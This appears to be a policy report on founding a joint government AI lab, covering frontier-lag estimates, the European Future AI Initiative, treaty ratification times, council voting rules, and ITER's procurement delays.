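The economic case for following starts from the claim that most organisations are held back by something other than the quality of the models. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of a tax authority looking for fraud. Existing models can compare declarations and pick out anomalies, but the authority has to justify every adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a newer model hardly helps with that. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, likewise think that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in using frontier AI in their governments and economies.

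Garicano and Saa-Requejo still want a coalition of middle powers to build an open-weight model "one or two tiers behind the frontier". The model would give members a fallback if they lost access to the best systems, and it would limit what the leading companies could charge. Cheap rivals already limit prices somewhat. When Garicano and Saa-Requejo wrote, the most widely used Chinese model cost $1.15 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, against $25 for Claude Opus 4.6.

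That price comparison also counts against their plan, because a public lab a year behind the frontier would trail models that other people have already paid for. The public lab's value depends on whether those models stay free to download and whether governments trust them. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* expects China's open-weight developers to run into funding difficulties, possibly before the end of 2026, and their models to be affected three to nine months later. If they stopped releasing models, even a mediocre public model would become valuable, but only if the lab were already running. Someone who helped write CFG's plan for a "CERN for AI" commented on the essay that they no longer favour a public effort to compete directly with the leading labs, but also doubt strategies that rely on open models.

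Safety research can tolerate some lag, depending on the kind of work. A technique for reading a model's internal workings, or for monitoring what it does, may well apply to the next generation with some adjustment. Ho and colleagues note that research on internal workings requires the weights but may not require the latest model. A measurement of how dangerous a model is goes out of date much sooner. DeepSeek V4 solved 32% of CAISI's hacking challenges, and someone who had tested only that model could not have known that GPT-5.5 would solve 71%. Researchers also cannot study a fault that first appears in a new generation until they have a model of that generation.

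For the second kind of work, access agreements with companies are better than a joint lab's own models, because the companies' models are the ones that need testing. Ho and colleagues think ordinary access over the internet is enough to develop many tests. They also warn that a separate institute could draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful, and suggest dual appointments to prevent this.

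Access agreements are a less dependable basis for strategic independence. In June 2026 the US government forbade Anthropic to serve its foreign partners, although the company was willing to. The Future Society, a think tank, warns that model access agreements can look like gifts while quietly eroding Europe's ability to decide for itself, according to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*. Chatham House describes an option in which countries commit fully to one superpower's ecosystem in return for guaranteed access, which would save money but give up the leverage that could make the guarantee hold. Winter-Levy and his colleagues recommend acquiring such leverage first, by controlling something in the supply chain that the United States needs. They think this would be worthwhile in almost any future, whether or not the gap between the best models and the cheap alternatives grows.

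A lab with its own model about a year old, plus tested access to the newest ones, could do most safety research, and its members would still have their own model if the access ended.

### Inspection before a joint lab

Some people who fear a catastrophe from AI within a few years oppose a joint lab for now. They think the world is short of enforcement and political will rather than research. They argue that without a pause, a new public lab would be one more developer, probably two or three generations behind. If there were a pause, governments would need a way to check compliance before they needed a lab. These critics want a treaty that sets a few "red lines" no developer may cross, followed by an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. They also argue that merging the leading companies into one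 project would be far harder than founding a new agency.

The monopoly plans support much of this argument, because a ban on frontier training would be useless without inspectors. Testing can also be quick. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weights as not yet published, so the two governments' institutes seem to have finished their first joint tests within eleven days. They didn't need a treaty, a council or a training cluster of their own to do this, and they found the model significantly weaker at hacking than the latest frontier systems.

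Inspection with legal force would take much longer. Ho and colleagues expect international standard-setting to be slow compared with AI development, and they say negotiations over verification are always difficult and often fail, as they did for the Biological Weapons Convention. The nuclear precedent doesn't clearly support putting the treaty first. The IAEA began work in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though the treaty greatly widened the agency's inspections.

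It is hard to say whether a joint lab would distract governments from inspection, though the two would compete for diplomats' time and some of the same experts. An inspectorate can tell a government that a foreign model is dangerous, but it can't replace that model if the supplier withdraws it. Putting inspection first, as the critics propose, therefore looks right for governments concerned only with catastrophic risk, but it doesn't solve the problem for those worried about dependency.

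### Deliberate and accidental delay

Slow purchasing of chips is a poor substitute for caution about releasing models. If a project holds back a finished model, its staff can test it and extend the delay if they find something wrong, but while the project waits for chips, it has no new model to examine. Gaps between council meetings are also no longer for a dangerous model than for a harmless one. People who want AI to slow down might still welcome a slow joint project, whatever the cause. If a worldwide ban held, even late chip deliveries would give legislators and safety researchers more time.

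Administrative delays and deliberate pauses use up the same lead. If a project is eight months ahead of its nearest rival and loses seven to approvals and purchasing, it has one month left for a deliberate pause. MacAskill's very large training runs have the same rationale, since the project moves quickly early so that it can stop later. Caution also requires equipment, and a project that can't buy chips promptly would have trouble adding monitoring like OpenAI's.

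The table gives rough tolerable lags for each purpose. They are estimates from the measurements above, and faster progress would shorten most of them.

| Purpose | Tolerable lag behind the frontier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial or military lead | Less than 3 months | Beyond that, rivals may be able to download an equal model |
| Cyber defence | As little as possible, and well under 6 months | Attackers can use open models 6–7 months behind |
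| Testing new models for dangerous abilities | None, but access to companies' models is enough | Older models may lack the abilities in question |
| Developing safety methods | About 12 months | Many methods carry over to newer models |
| Fallback if a supplier cuts off access | 3–8 months while good open models are available and trusted; 12 months or more otherwise | The public model has to be better than the free alternative |
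| Office work and public services | 6–12 months; 24 months for simple, established tasks | Law and organisation limit the benefit of newer models |
| Monopoly on frontier training | No limit if the ban holds everywhere; otherwise total delays must stay below the lead over the best outsider, now about 3–8 months | An outsider that catches up ends the monopoly |
| Inspection | No model needed, but test results within weeks of a release | Companies replace their flagship models about every two months |

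## How long founding agreements take

A joint AI project can't start catching up until it is founded, and private developers keep releasing models while governments negotiate. The newest such project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), is a planned non-profit lab that seven countries and the European Commission launched on 2 December 2026. It still needs approvals before it can take its intended legal form. Unlike waits for council votes, which recur in every model cycle, the founding delay happens only once.

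### From a proposal to the first staff

A proposal for a joint laboratory can circulate for years because no government has to answer it. It advances when a minister or head of government adopts it and gives officials time to work on it. Founding times are therefore hard to compare, because counting from the first speech gives a much longer figure than counting from the first formal negotiation, even for the same organisation.

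Negotiators then have to settle what the project is for, who pays, who votes and who owns the results. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, written before an earlier planned launch of a European lab, names five things for the founders to get right: mission, resource sharing, security, choice of leader and governance. Several of these can delay the others. A government may not want to promise computing time until it knows who will own the resulting models, and a good candidate for director may not want the job until the money is certain. Founders can go faster by leaving questions open, but then the new council has to answer them while the staff wait.

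The choice of site is often the hardest item to agree on, because only one country gets the building and most of the jobs that come with it. The European Union wanted to build the ITER reactor in France, Japan wanted to host it, and the other members took sides. The compromise put the reactor in France but gave Japan an outsized share of the contracts and staff posts, support for research facilities in Japan, and the right to propose the first Director-General. The dispute delayed the whole organisation, because the members signed the treaty only after settling it.

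An AI lab can avoid part of this problem because its researchers don't have to work beside the computers. One country can host the staff and others can host the computers. Splitting one large cluster among several countries to satisfy them all would be less sensible, since a frontier training run needs many closely connected chips.

Elections, full parliamentary calendars and unrelated disputes can delay ratification. ITER's members signed their treaty in 2006, but it did not take effect until 2007.

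The number of ratifications that a treaty requires makes a large difference. Suppose seven countries sign, and each is equally likely to ratify at any time between 6 and 24 months later, independently of the others. If *n* countries sign and the treaty takes effect after *k* of them ratify, the average wait in months is

6 + 18 × *k*/(*n* + 1).

The treaty takes effect after almost 22 months on average if all seven countries have to ratify it, and after 15 months if four are enough. The remaining countries can join later, but a project that needs a particular country's money or chips still has to wait for that country to ratify. Real ratifications aren't independent, because parliaments watch one another and some governments wait to see whether the largest member goes ahead.

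Even then the organisation may have no permanent staff. The council still has to meet, appoint a Director-General and adopt staff and financial rules. Officials can draft the rules and advertise the posts during ratification, and member states can lend staff in the meantime. If neither happens, founding the organisation takes months longer than necessary.

### Ways round ratification

Governments have often started work before a treaty took effect, or done without a new treaty altogether. Each route gives something up.

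| Route | Permanence | Legal immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional council or interim agreement | Temporary, and members may hesitate to sign long contracts | Usually limited to what the host state grants in the meantime |
| Provisional application of a signed treaty | A state can normally end it by announcing that it won't ratify | As far as each state's existing law allows |
| Memorandum between agencies | Weak, since agencies can usually withdraw or let it lapse | None of its own |
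| Company under national law | Can last indefinitely, but shareholders can stop funding it | Normally none, so the host's courts, taxes and regulators apply |
| Existing EU legal form | Fairly strong, within the limits of EU law | Less than a treaty organisation normally has |

A provisional council planned CERN's laboratory before the permanent organisation existed. Intelsat also began under an interim agreement. For an AI lab, a provisional body could recruit a director, write the specification for a cluster and negotiate for electricity. It would have more trouble signing a multi-year order for chips, because the supplier would want to know who pays if the permanent body is never created.

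Under provisional application, governments follow a signed treaty before they have all ratified it, as far as their own laws permit. The members of ITER and the partners in the Space Station both made such arrangements. The Station's first module went into orbit the same year its treaty was signed. A government still cannot spend money its parliament has not approved, so provisional application helps most where members already have funded programmes, as the space agencies did.

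Agencies can also cooperate through a memorandum, without a treaty. One example comes from the detectors that discovered gravitational waves, the tiny ripples in space that colliding black holes send out. Katsanevas, Sanders and colleagues (2021), writing for an international committee of gravitational-wave scientists, describe a 2006 memorandum between LIGO in the United States and Virgo in Italy. The two projects agreed to analyse all their data as one set and publish full results jointly, but each kept its own management and funders. British, German and Australian groups contributed to an upgrade of LIGO through similar memoranda, which gave them scientific rights but little say in how the project was run.

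The arrangement worked very well for analysis. LIGO's own detectors supplied the data for the first discovery, but many participants thought that scrutiny by both teams helped other scientists accept the claim quickly. The arrangement worked less well for operating the detectors. A joint committee coordinated the observing runs but had little power over either project's plans, and participation was voluntary. The two projects managed one month of joint observing, in August 2017, and by luck they detected two neutron stars merging that month. Katsanevas and colleagues warn against taking this success as proof that a similar agreement will be enough for the next generation of detectors, which will cost $1 billion or more per site.

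A memorandum therefore suits AI labs that want to share test results or safety methods, where each can do its part when it is ready. It is a poor basis for a joint training run, because if one agency withdrew its chips halfway through, the others would have no strong legal claim against it and might have to stop or shrink the run.

A company under national law can sign contracts and hire people as soon as its founders register it. European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, is a German limited company with shareholders from several countries and is backed by an agreement between governments. A British company prepared the Square Kilometre Array, a pair of radio telescopes in Australia and South Africa, before a treaty organisation took over. The telescopes' approach looks attractive for AI because the company can begin work while the treaty goes through parliaments. But moving staff, contracts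 and intellectual property into the new organisation later takes some effort, and until then the host government can regulate the company like any other. A joint lab set up as an American company would be as exposed as Anthropic was to an order like the June 2026 ban on foreign access, whatever its foreign shareholders wanted.

EU countries can also use an existing EU legal form, such as the joint undertaking or the European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), which is meant for digital projects run by several member states. This avoids the need for a new treaty, but the founders still have to get approval from EU institutions and money from national budgets. They also have to fit the project into rules written for other purposes. Those rules matter most if the founders want full partners from outside the EU. CFG wants to include Canadian, Swiss and British participants, who could be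 equal members of a new treaty organisation but may have a smaller role in an EU body.

### The European Future AI Initiative

EFAI takes the EU route. Its founding states are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. According to *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), published by the French president's office, the lab will do open research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power for universities. The founders also want it to keep researchers in Europe and produce new companies. They say its programme will go beyond large language models, so EFAI may not try to release a direct competitor to GPT or Claude every year.

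Its origins go back at least to 18 November 2025, when nearly all EU countries attended a summit on digital sovereignty that France and Germany had called in Berlin. The Council of the European Union's *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025) lists advancing Europe's frontier AI capabilities among the commitments made there. CFG described a "European Frontier AI Initiative" that France, Germany and the Commission would launch in the first quarter of 2026. This was probably the same project under an earlier name, since both were to be public-private, non-profit labs with the same three backers. On 6 February, MLex reported that the initiative's funding, location and leadership were undecided.

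| Date | Step | Months after the Berlin summit |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Commitments on frontier AI in Berlin | 0 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Original launch date for the Frontier AI Initiative | 1–4 |
| 6 February 2026 | Funding, location and leadership still undecided | 2½ |
| 2 December 2026 | Seven states and the Commission launch EFAI | 12½ |
| Second quarter of 2027 | Expected start of operations | 16–19 |

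Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports when EFAI is expected to begin work, which is four to seven months after its launch and 16 to 19 months after the Berlin summit. The longer figure is fairer for comparing EFAI with a company, because the founders were already choosing partners and looking for money between the summit and the launch. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release five or six flagship models in those 12½ months.

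If the Frontier AI Initiative did become EFAI, its launch slipped by eight to eleven months. CFG estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, even an eight-month delay more than doubles the cost.

A single government can do some of this faster. On 3 December 2025, SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, announced a €125 million competition to create up to three frontier AI labs. According to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*, juries were due to hear applicants in late June 2026, and the first ten teams were due to start work in July, about seven months after the announcement. SPRIND had an easier task, because it was giving money to teams and didn't have to create an institution that several states would own. But creating such an institution presumably took up much of EFAI's extra time.

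EFAI's founders expect more than €1 billion for the first stage. Private partners, including the German technology company Schwarz Digits and the chipmaker AMD, have initially committed €800 million over five years. That averages €160 million a year, about what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every two days in the third quarter of 2026.

The computing time is worth more than this comparison suggests. The participating countries plan to give EFAI access to public machines for 100 million GPU hours a year over five years. (A GPU is the type of processor most AI models train on, and one GPU running for one hour makes one GPU hour.) A year has 8,760 hours, so

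100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 GPUs running all year.

This is more than twice what CFG thought one EU AI Factory could afford in early 2025, but about a ninth of the size of the clusters that leading companies were building then. If each GPU performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a plausible rate for an Nvidia H100 in a large training run, the year's allowance would total about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly seven times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Newer chips would perform more operations in the same time.

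To put all those hours into one model in a three-month run, EFAI would need about 46,000 GPUs at once. Public supercomputers have other users, and hours scattered over several national centres are much better for many medium-sized experiments than for one big run. That may suit a lab looking for new methods. If EFAI finds one and wants to test it at the frontier, it will probably need a larger machine, perhaps one of the EU's planned AI gigafactories. Award decisions for those are expected around the start of 2027, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*.

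Several parts of the plan were still unapproved at the launch. The founders want EFAI to become an EDIC, but the responsible bodies had yet to authorise this or approve the allocation of matching funds. The Commission promised to speed up both procedures. The participating countries were "planning" to provide the computing time, which is weaker than a commitment.

EFAI could miss its 2027 start if any of these approvals runs late. While the EDIC application goes through, the founders can choose a director, recruit researchers and agree on access to particular machines. Research could even begin before the consortium legally exists if the private partners pay the first salaries through an existing organisation, but if they insist on waiting for the matching funds, it can't start until the approvals come.

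<!-- Editor's note: the comparative table, median and range for CERN, ESO, ITER, the Space Station, the SKA Observatory and European XFEL are missing because no supplied page supports their dates. The undated remarks on ITER's site dispute and on how CERN, ITER, the Space Station, European XFEL and the SKA began, and the H100 rate, come from general knowledge and need checking. -->

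## How councils vote and what a veto costs

The waiting times calculated earlier assume that a council approves every request at the first opportunity. How often it does so depends on how many members have to agree, which varies widely between projects and between decisions.

Under unanimity every member has to vote in favour, so each has a veto. Consensus is slightly easier to reach. The CERN Council's rules of procedure (CERN, 2023) define it as general support without a vote or an objection from any member state, so a government with doubts can let a proposal through by staying silent. A simple majority is more than half of the votes, and a qualified majority is a higher threshold, such as two thirds. Members may have one vote each, or votes may be weighted by contribution, shareholding or population. Intelsat weighted votes by investment, and Forethought's plan for a similar AI project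 would give the United States 52% of the votes, enough to win any simple-majority vote alone.

The number of votes needed also depends on whether a threshold refers to all members or only to those voting. CERN has 25 members, so two thirds of all members means 17 votes in favour. Abstaining then has the same effect as voting no. If the threshold is two thirds of those voting, and only the 13 members needed for a quorum attend and vote, nine votes are enough.

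### Who decides what

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each state one vote and requires only a simple majority unless it specifies a higher threshold. ITER's members need unanimity much more often. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006, Official Journal of the European Union) lists the council's powers under 26 headings, 12 of which require unanimity. The table compares these two with the European Space Agency (ESA), the Space Station and EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that buys supercomputers for Europe.

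| Decision | CERN | ITER | ESA | Space Station | EuroHPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Two thirds of those voting | Consensus, otherwise a weighted vote | Two thirds of all members, or of participants for a programme's budget | Each partner sets its own | EU plus half of the states (administrative budget) |
| Cost ceiling | Two thirds of all members; to change it, also no participant voting against | Unanimity | Unanimity on five-year funding for compulsory activities | Each partner sets its own | EU law, which governments can amend by qualified majority |
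| Director | Two thirds of all members | Unanimity | Two thirds of all members | No common director | EU plus half of the states |
| New members | Unanimity | Unanimity | Unanimity | A matter for the governments | EU plus half of the states |
| Change of schedule | Simple majority, or two thirds of all members if it redefines a programme | Consensus, otherwise a weighted vote | Simple majority on annual work plans | Consensus, otherwise NASA decides | EU plus 55% of member states with 65% of their population (purchasing plans) |

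Each year, ITER's council updates the project plan, including the schedule, by weighted vote if necessary. But if a delay pushes the cost beyond the range the members have allowed, they must agree unanimously on a new total budget. A majority can therefore accept a later completion date but may be unable to fund it. At ESA, ministers meet only every two or three years to set the level of resources and start or end programmes.

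CERN's council can set a minimum period for which states take part in a programme and a spending limit for that period. Any participating state can then block a higher limit by voting against it, but a reluctant state can abstain without blocking it.

Under EuroHPC's statutes, the European Union has half the votes on every question, so the participating states can't outvote it. When the board approves a call for tenders or a winning bid for a particular machine, the states share the other half according to what each contributes to that machine, and a proposal needs 75% of all votes. If one host country pays at least half of the states' contribution, it has at least 25% of all votes, so it and the European Commission can decide by themselves. That is probably about as fast as a vote among governments can be.

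The next table applies three of these rule sets to the model cycle. It is an interpretation, since the rules were not written with AI in mind.

| Decision in the model cycle | CERN's rules | ITER's rules | Space Station's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year's budget for computing and staff | Two thirds of those voting | Weighted vote if consensus fails | Each partner decides for itself |
| Cluster that exceeds the spending limit | Two thirds of all members, with no participant against | Unanimity | The partner that pays decides |
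| Start of a planned training run | Director if authorised, otherwise a simple majority | Director if within the approved plan, otherwise a weighted vote | NASA decides if consensus fails |
| Change during a run | Director if authorised | Director if within the approved plan | NASA decides, but a partner can hold back its own machines |
| Release of the model | Publication is compulsory | Weighted vote on rules for sharing information; unanimity on cooperation agreements | Consultation between governments if the issue is political |

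The older rules would suit an AI lab badly, as the last row shows. CERN's convention requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, so a lab bound by the same convention would have no clear way to withhold a dangerous model.

The European Union came closer to what an AI lab needs in January 2026, when it adopted rules for its planned AI gigafactories. Each gigafactory's consortium keeps its operational autonomy and needs advance approval only for certain decisions, from a body representing the Commission and the states that fund the gigafactory. These decisions include major changes of ownership or purpose, and access agreements with foreign organisations that might raise security concerns.

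### The trade-off between protection and speed

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed how a group's members should choose a voting rule. Each member faces two kinds of cost. External costs are the losses a member suffers when others outvote it. According to the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, on Econlib, these fall as the rule requires more people to agree and reach zero at unanimity, because nobody willingly accepts a loss they can block. Decision costs are the time and effort spent reaching agreement, and they rise with the number who must consent.

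If *E*(*k*) is a member's expected external cost when *k* members have to agree, and *D*(*k*) is its expected decision cost, the best rule is the *k* that minimises

*E*(*k*) + *D*(*k*).

At the best *k*, requiring one more vote would raise decision costs about as much as it lowered external costs. In *The Costs of Decision-Making* (also on Econlib), Buchanan and Tullock accept that a single decision-maker would be most efficient if only decision costs mattered. But the other members would then have no protection against choices that hurt them.

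The best voting rule therefore depends on the decision. A veto over changes to members' contributions may be worth the delay, because the question comes up rarely and a member could lose a great deal if the others could raise its contribution without its consent. It makes sense to leave decisions during a training run to one person, because waiting leaves expensive machines idle. Release is harder to decide because a dangerous model could harm every member, but a model that waits for approval loses value each month.

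### How likely a proposal is to pass

The sociologist James Coleman proposed a way to measure how easily a group can reach a decision under its rules. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, called this the group's power to act. To calculate it, we list every possible combination of members voting in favour and count those that would win. With *N* members there are 2<sup>*N*</sup> combinations, so if ω of them win, the measure is

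*A* = ω / 2<sup>*N*</sup>,

as *Voting in the European Union* sets out. This is also the chance that a proposal passes if every member decides by tossing a coin.

Seven members can cast 128 combinations of yes and no votes. A proposal passes in only one of these under unanimity, in 29 if five votes are enough, and in 64 if four are. Coleman's measure is therefore 0.008, 0.23 and 0.5 for the three rules.

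In practice, a director rarely puts forward a proposal that each government is as likely to reject as to accept. Suppose each member is in favour with probability *p*, independently of the others. If *q* votes are enough, the proposal passes with probability

*P* = Σ C(7, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>7−*k*</sup>, summed from *k* = *q* to 7,

where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of seven.

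| Chance that each member is in favour | All seven needed | Five of seven | Four of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Coleman's measure) | 0.008 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.996 | 0.9998 |

In a council of seven, a proposal that each government is 90% likely to support fails more often than not if the vote must be unanimous. Requiring only five votes removes nearly all of that risk, and lowering the threshold to four makes little further difference. Unanimity also gets harder to reach as more members join. With 25 members, the same proposal passes only 7% of the time under unanimity but more than 99.9% of the time if 17 votes are enough.

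We can add this to the earlier calculation of waiting times. Suppose the staff resubmit a failed proposal at every meeting and the members make up their minds afresh each time. A proposal then needs 1/*P* meetings on average. For *n* approvals in a row and a meeting every *m* months, the average total becomes

*m*/2 + (*n*/*P* − 1)*m*.

With six-monthly meetings and *p* = 0.9, three approvals take about 35 months under unanimity and 15½ months if five of seven votes are enough. The private companies would release almost three generations of models in 35 months. With monthly meetings, three approvals take about six months under unanimity and just over two and a half if five votes are enough. Frequent meetings greatly shorten the delay a veto causes, provided the work between approvals takes less than a month.

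### Why governments don't vote independently

Governments read the same technical reports, talk to one another before meetings and often vote with their allies. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (2017) extends Coleman's measure to cases where a common influence affects all the votes. In the extreme case, where all seven members always vote the same way, a proposal that each supports with probability 0.9 passes with probability 0.9 under any of the three rules. If they instead vote as two independent blocs, one of four members and one of three, it passes with probability 0.81 under unanimity or a five-of-seven rule, and 0.9 under a four-of-seven rule. The table therefore probably overstates how slow unanimity is and how reliable majority voting is.

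However, a government that objects in June will usually object again in December for the same reason unless someone changes the proposal. The average of 35 months may therefore be too low for a serious dispute and too high for a small one.

Concessions can turn an opponent into a supporter. In the deal that settled the dispute over ITER's site, Europe agreed to hand over to Japan a part of its own in-kind contribution worth about 10% of the construction costs, according to the European Commission. An AI project could offer computing time or early access to models instead. But if members expect concessions, each has a reason to exaggerate its objections, and a veto makes this tactic far more effective.

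### Votes and vetoes in practice

Councils that can vote often try to avoid it. CERN (2007) set a simple majority for appointing the chairs of its committees and other officers but called consensus "desirable". Its later rules let the council require consensus for major decisions in order to secure strong political support, and their examples all concern new members or associates. ITER and EuroHPC both require an effort to reach consensus before a vote.

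CERN limits the delay this can cause. If a proposal needs the Finance Committee's recommendation and doesn't get it, the council sends it back to the managers or the committee. After a second refusal, the council can vote anyway. CERN's members also have some less obvious vetoes. Once the council has adopted a meeting's agenda, any state can block a new item, which could be awkward for a lab with urgent business.

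Agreement can take months even when no country has a veto. The Council of the EU recorded that the Commission sent EU governments its proposal for the gigafactory rules on 15 July 2025. The governments opened a written vote on 15 January 2026 and completed it the next day. All delegations voted in favour, although a qualified majority would have been enough, according to the Council's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026). The steps before the vote took nearly all of the six months. A lower threshold would have saved time only if it had led the governments to settle their differences sooner, and the result doesn't show whether it would have.

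It is hard to know how often a single member delays a budget or a schedule, because the minutes of CERN's closed sessions normally record only the conclusions, and a proposal that a director withdraws after one government objects in private never reaches a vote. The dispute over ITER's site is the clearest case of members blocking one another, but it happened before the ITER organisation existed.

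A member's own procedures can also slow it down. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Fusion energy* reports on the EU's decision to provide €5.61 billion for ITER from 2021 to 2027. The Commission proposed the funding in June 2018, and EU governments were due to adopt it in early 2021, more than two and a half years later. The funding period had only just begun, so this didn't necessarily delay the reactor. But the EU has one seat at ITER, and its 27 or so governments have to settle funding among themselves before it can commit the money.

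### When the lead agency decides

The Space Station's partners compromised between a veto and a majority vote. Under NASA and ESA's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998), a board of the five agencies coordinates how they operate and use the station, and its members try to reach consensus. If they can't agree in time, the NASA representative, who chairs the board, decides. NASA also chairs the board that controls the station's configuration and assembly sequence. Partners can appeal that chair's decisions, but NASA can go ahead with its own parts in the meantime.

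The rule doesn't apply to mainly political issues, which the governments have to resolve through consultation. And while a dispute continues, a partner can refuse to carry out the decision on the parts it provides. If a joint AI project adopted this rule and one member owned the training cluster, the lead agency could order a run but couldn't make that member start it.

A disagreement between the station's partners could last for months. Russia wanted to fly Dennis Tito, an American businessman who became the station's first fare-paying visitor, on a Soyuz spacecraft in April 2001, and the other partners raised concerns. They had been meeting about it since January by the time the board took up Russia's request on 24 April, according to SpaceNews' *Multilateral Coordination Board (MCB) Meeting of April 24, 2001* (2001). Tito flew that month. NASA's casting decision evidently didn't produce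 a quick answer when another partner owned the spacecraft.

A lead agency can act faster if it also pays for most of the project. The gravitational-wave observatories work roughly this way. Katsanevas and colleagues report that each project sets its detector's design and schedule with the approval of its main funder or, at Virgo, its two largest funders. For an AI project, the equivalent would be a country that provides most of the chips and money, while the other members have rights to use the results but little control.

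### The case for keeping some vetoes

Governments may not join a project in which others can outvote them on money or security. A finance ministry that agrees to pay a tenth of the cost will want to know how much that is, and it can't know if a majority can raise the total without its consent. A project may therefore be possible only if each government can veto the total budget and the admission of new members.

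A majority also has limited means of making a government pay. At CERN, a member loses its vote only after its arrears exceed its contributions for the current and previous years combined. Members can also leave. Withdrawal from CERN takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the state gives notice, and withdrawal from EuroHPC takes six months. If the other members of an AI lab outvoted one that supplied a third of its computing power, and that member left, the lab could lose more time than it would have spent negotiating.

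These arguments are strongest for decisions that commit a member's money or territory, or that release a dangerous model. They are weaker for choosing a supplier or starting a training run that the members have already paid for. For safety decisions, the default when members disagree also matters. A single government can block a model's release if release requires unanimity, and can keep a training run going if a pause does.

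Founders who want to make stopping easy might let any member pause a run. If each of seven members independently has a 10% chance of objecting, there is a 52% chance that at least one will object and pause the run. Requiring two objections lowers the chance of a pause to 15%, and requiring three lowers it to less than 3%.

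## How shared-out work slows a project: ITER and the Space Station

After a council approves a plan, the members still have to deliver what they promised. ITER's members mostly contribute parts, which each buys from its own industry. Europe covers 5/11 of the construction cost, and the other six members cover 1/11 each.

Governments like this arrangement because their money pays for jobs and skills at home. The European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025) explains that members divided the manufacturing according to their interests and what their industries could make. Bernard Bigot, who became ITER's Director-General in March 2015, acknowledged in a *Nature* article that year that the system trains specialists and helps industries develop, but concluded that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

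### How ITER buys a part

ITER's central team in France is responsible for the overall design but doesn't order most of the parts. For each package of work, it signs a procurement arrangement with one member's domestic agency, which manages that member's contribution and is legally independent of the central team. The arrangement sets out the technical specifications. The agency then invites bids, chooses a company and signs the contract. If the central engineers later want the company to change something, they have to go through the agency. ITER planned 139 of these arrangements and had signed 104 by the end of 2014, for a machine with up to a million components.

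A late contract can hold up the work that depends on it. In December 2011, ITER's builders finished a hall for making ring-shaped magnets up to 24 metres across. According to Bigot, the hall was still idle in 2015 because the contracts for its tools had come late.

Assembly also has to wait for the last part to arrive. Suppose *n* members each deliver one part, and each part is late by an average of *t* months. If the delays are independent and follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and long ones rare, the last part is late by an average of

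*t* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*).

If each supplier is late by an average of three months, a project with one supplier loses 3 months on average and a project with seven loses 7.8. A private company with seven suppliers faces the same problem, but it can often cancel a late order and buy elsewhere. ITER first has to persuade a member to give up work that the member joined partly to get.

### The vacuum vessel

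ITER did move some of the work on its vacuum vessel between members. The vessel is the doughnut-shaped steel chamber where the fusion will take place, and the central team's contractors have to weld it together from nine sectors, each more than 14 metres tall and weighing 440 tonnes. Russia and India supply other pieces of the vessel. Europe was originally going to make seven of the sectors and Korea two, but in 2016 ITER transferred two of Europe's to Korea.

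The table's dates for the sectors come from sources including ITER's *4th Korean vacuum vessel sector delivered*, Marine Link's *Hyundai to Build ITER Vacuum Vessel* (2016), *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues* by Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and colleagues, and World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2008 | Korea's agency signs the arrangement for two sectors |
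| 2010 | Hyundai Heavy Industries wins the order |
| October 2012 | Hyundai starts cutting steel |
| July 2016 | Hyundai wins a $101.6 million order for Europe's two sectors, due by 2020 |
| August 2020 | The first Korean sector reaches France |
| April 2022 | The second of the two transferred sectors arrives |
| May 2022 | ITER lowers the first module (a sector with its magnets and heat shield) into the assembly pit |
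| September 2022 | ITER stops assembling modules |
| September 2024 | Assembly resumes |
| April 2025 | The first repaired module goes into the pit |
| October 2026 | Europe's last sector arrives |

The first sector had passed its factory tests in April 2020. ITER's *Korea completes first vacuum vessel sector* reports that it met all the technical specifications, and that inspectors and Hyundai's quality staff had checked 45,000 points. But when ITER's staff examined the first three sectors delivered, they found the edges too far from their intended shape for the automatic welding tools. Hyundai had built each sector from four segments. In *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues*, Noh (2025) explains that the edges were cut before the segments were welded together, without allowing for how much the welding would shrink the steel.

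The repairs needed little metal compared with the weight of the sectors. ITER's *Where are we at?* estimates that two sectors needed about 24 kilograms each to fill the hollows, and the worst one about 400. But ITER had no tool for turning over a 440-tonne sector so that workers could reach both sides.

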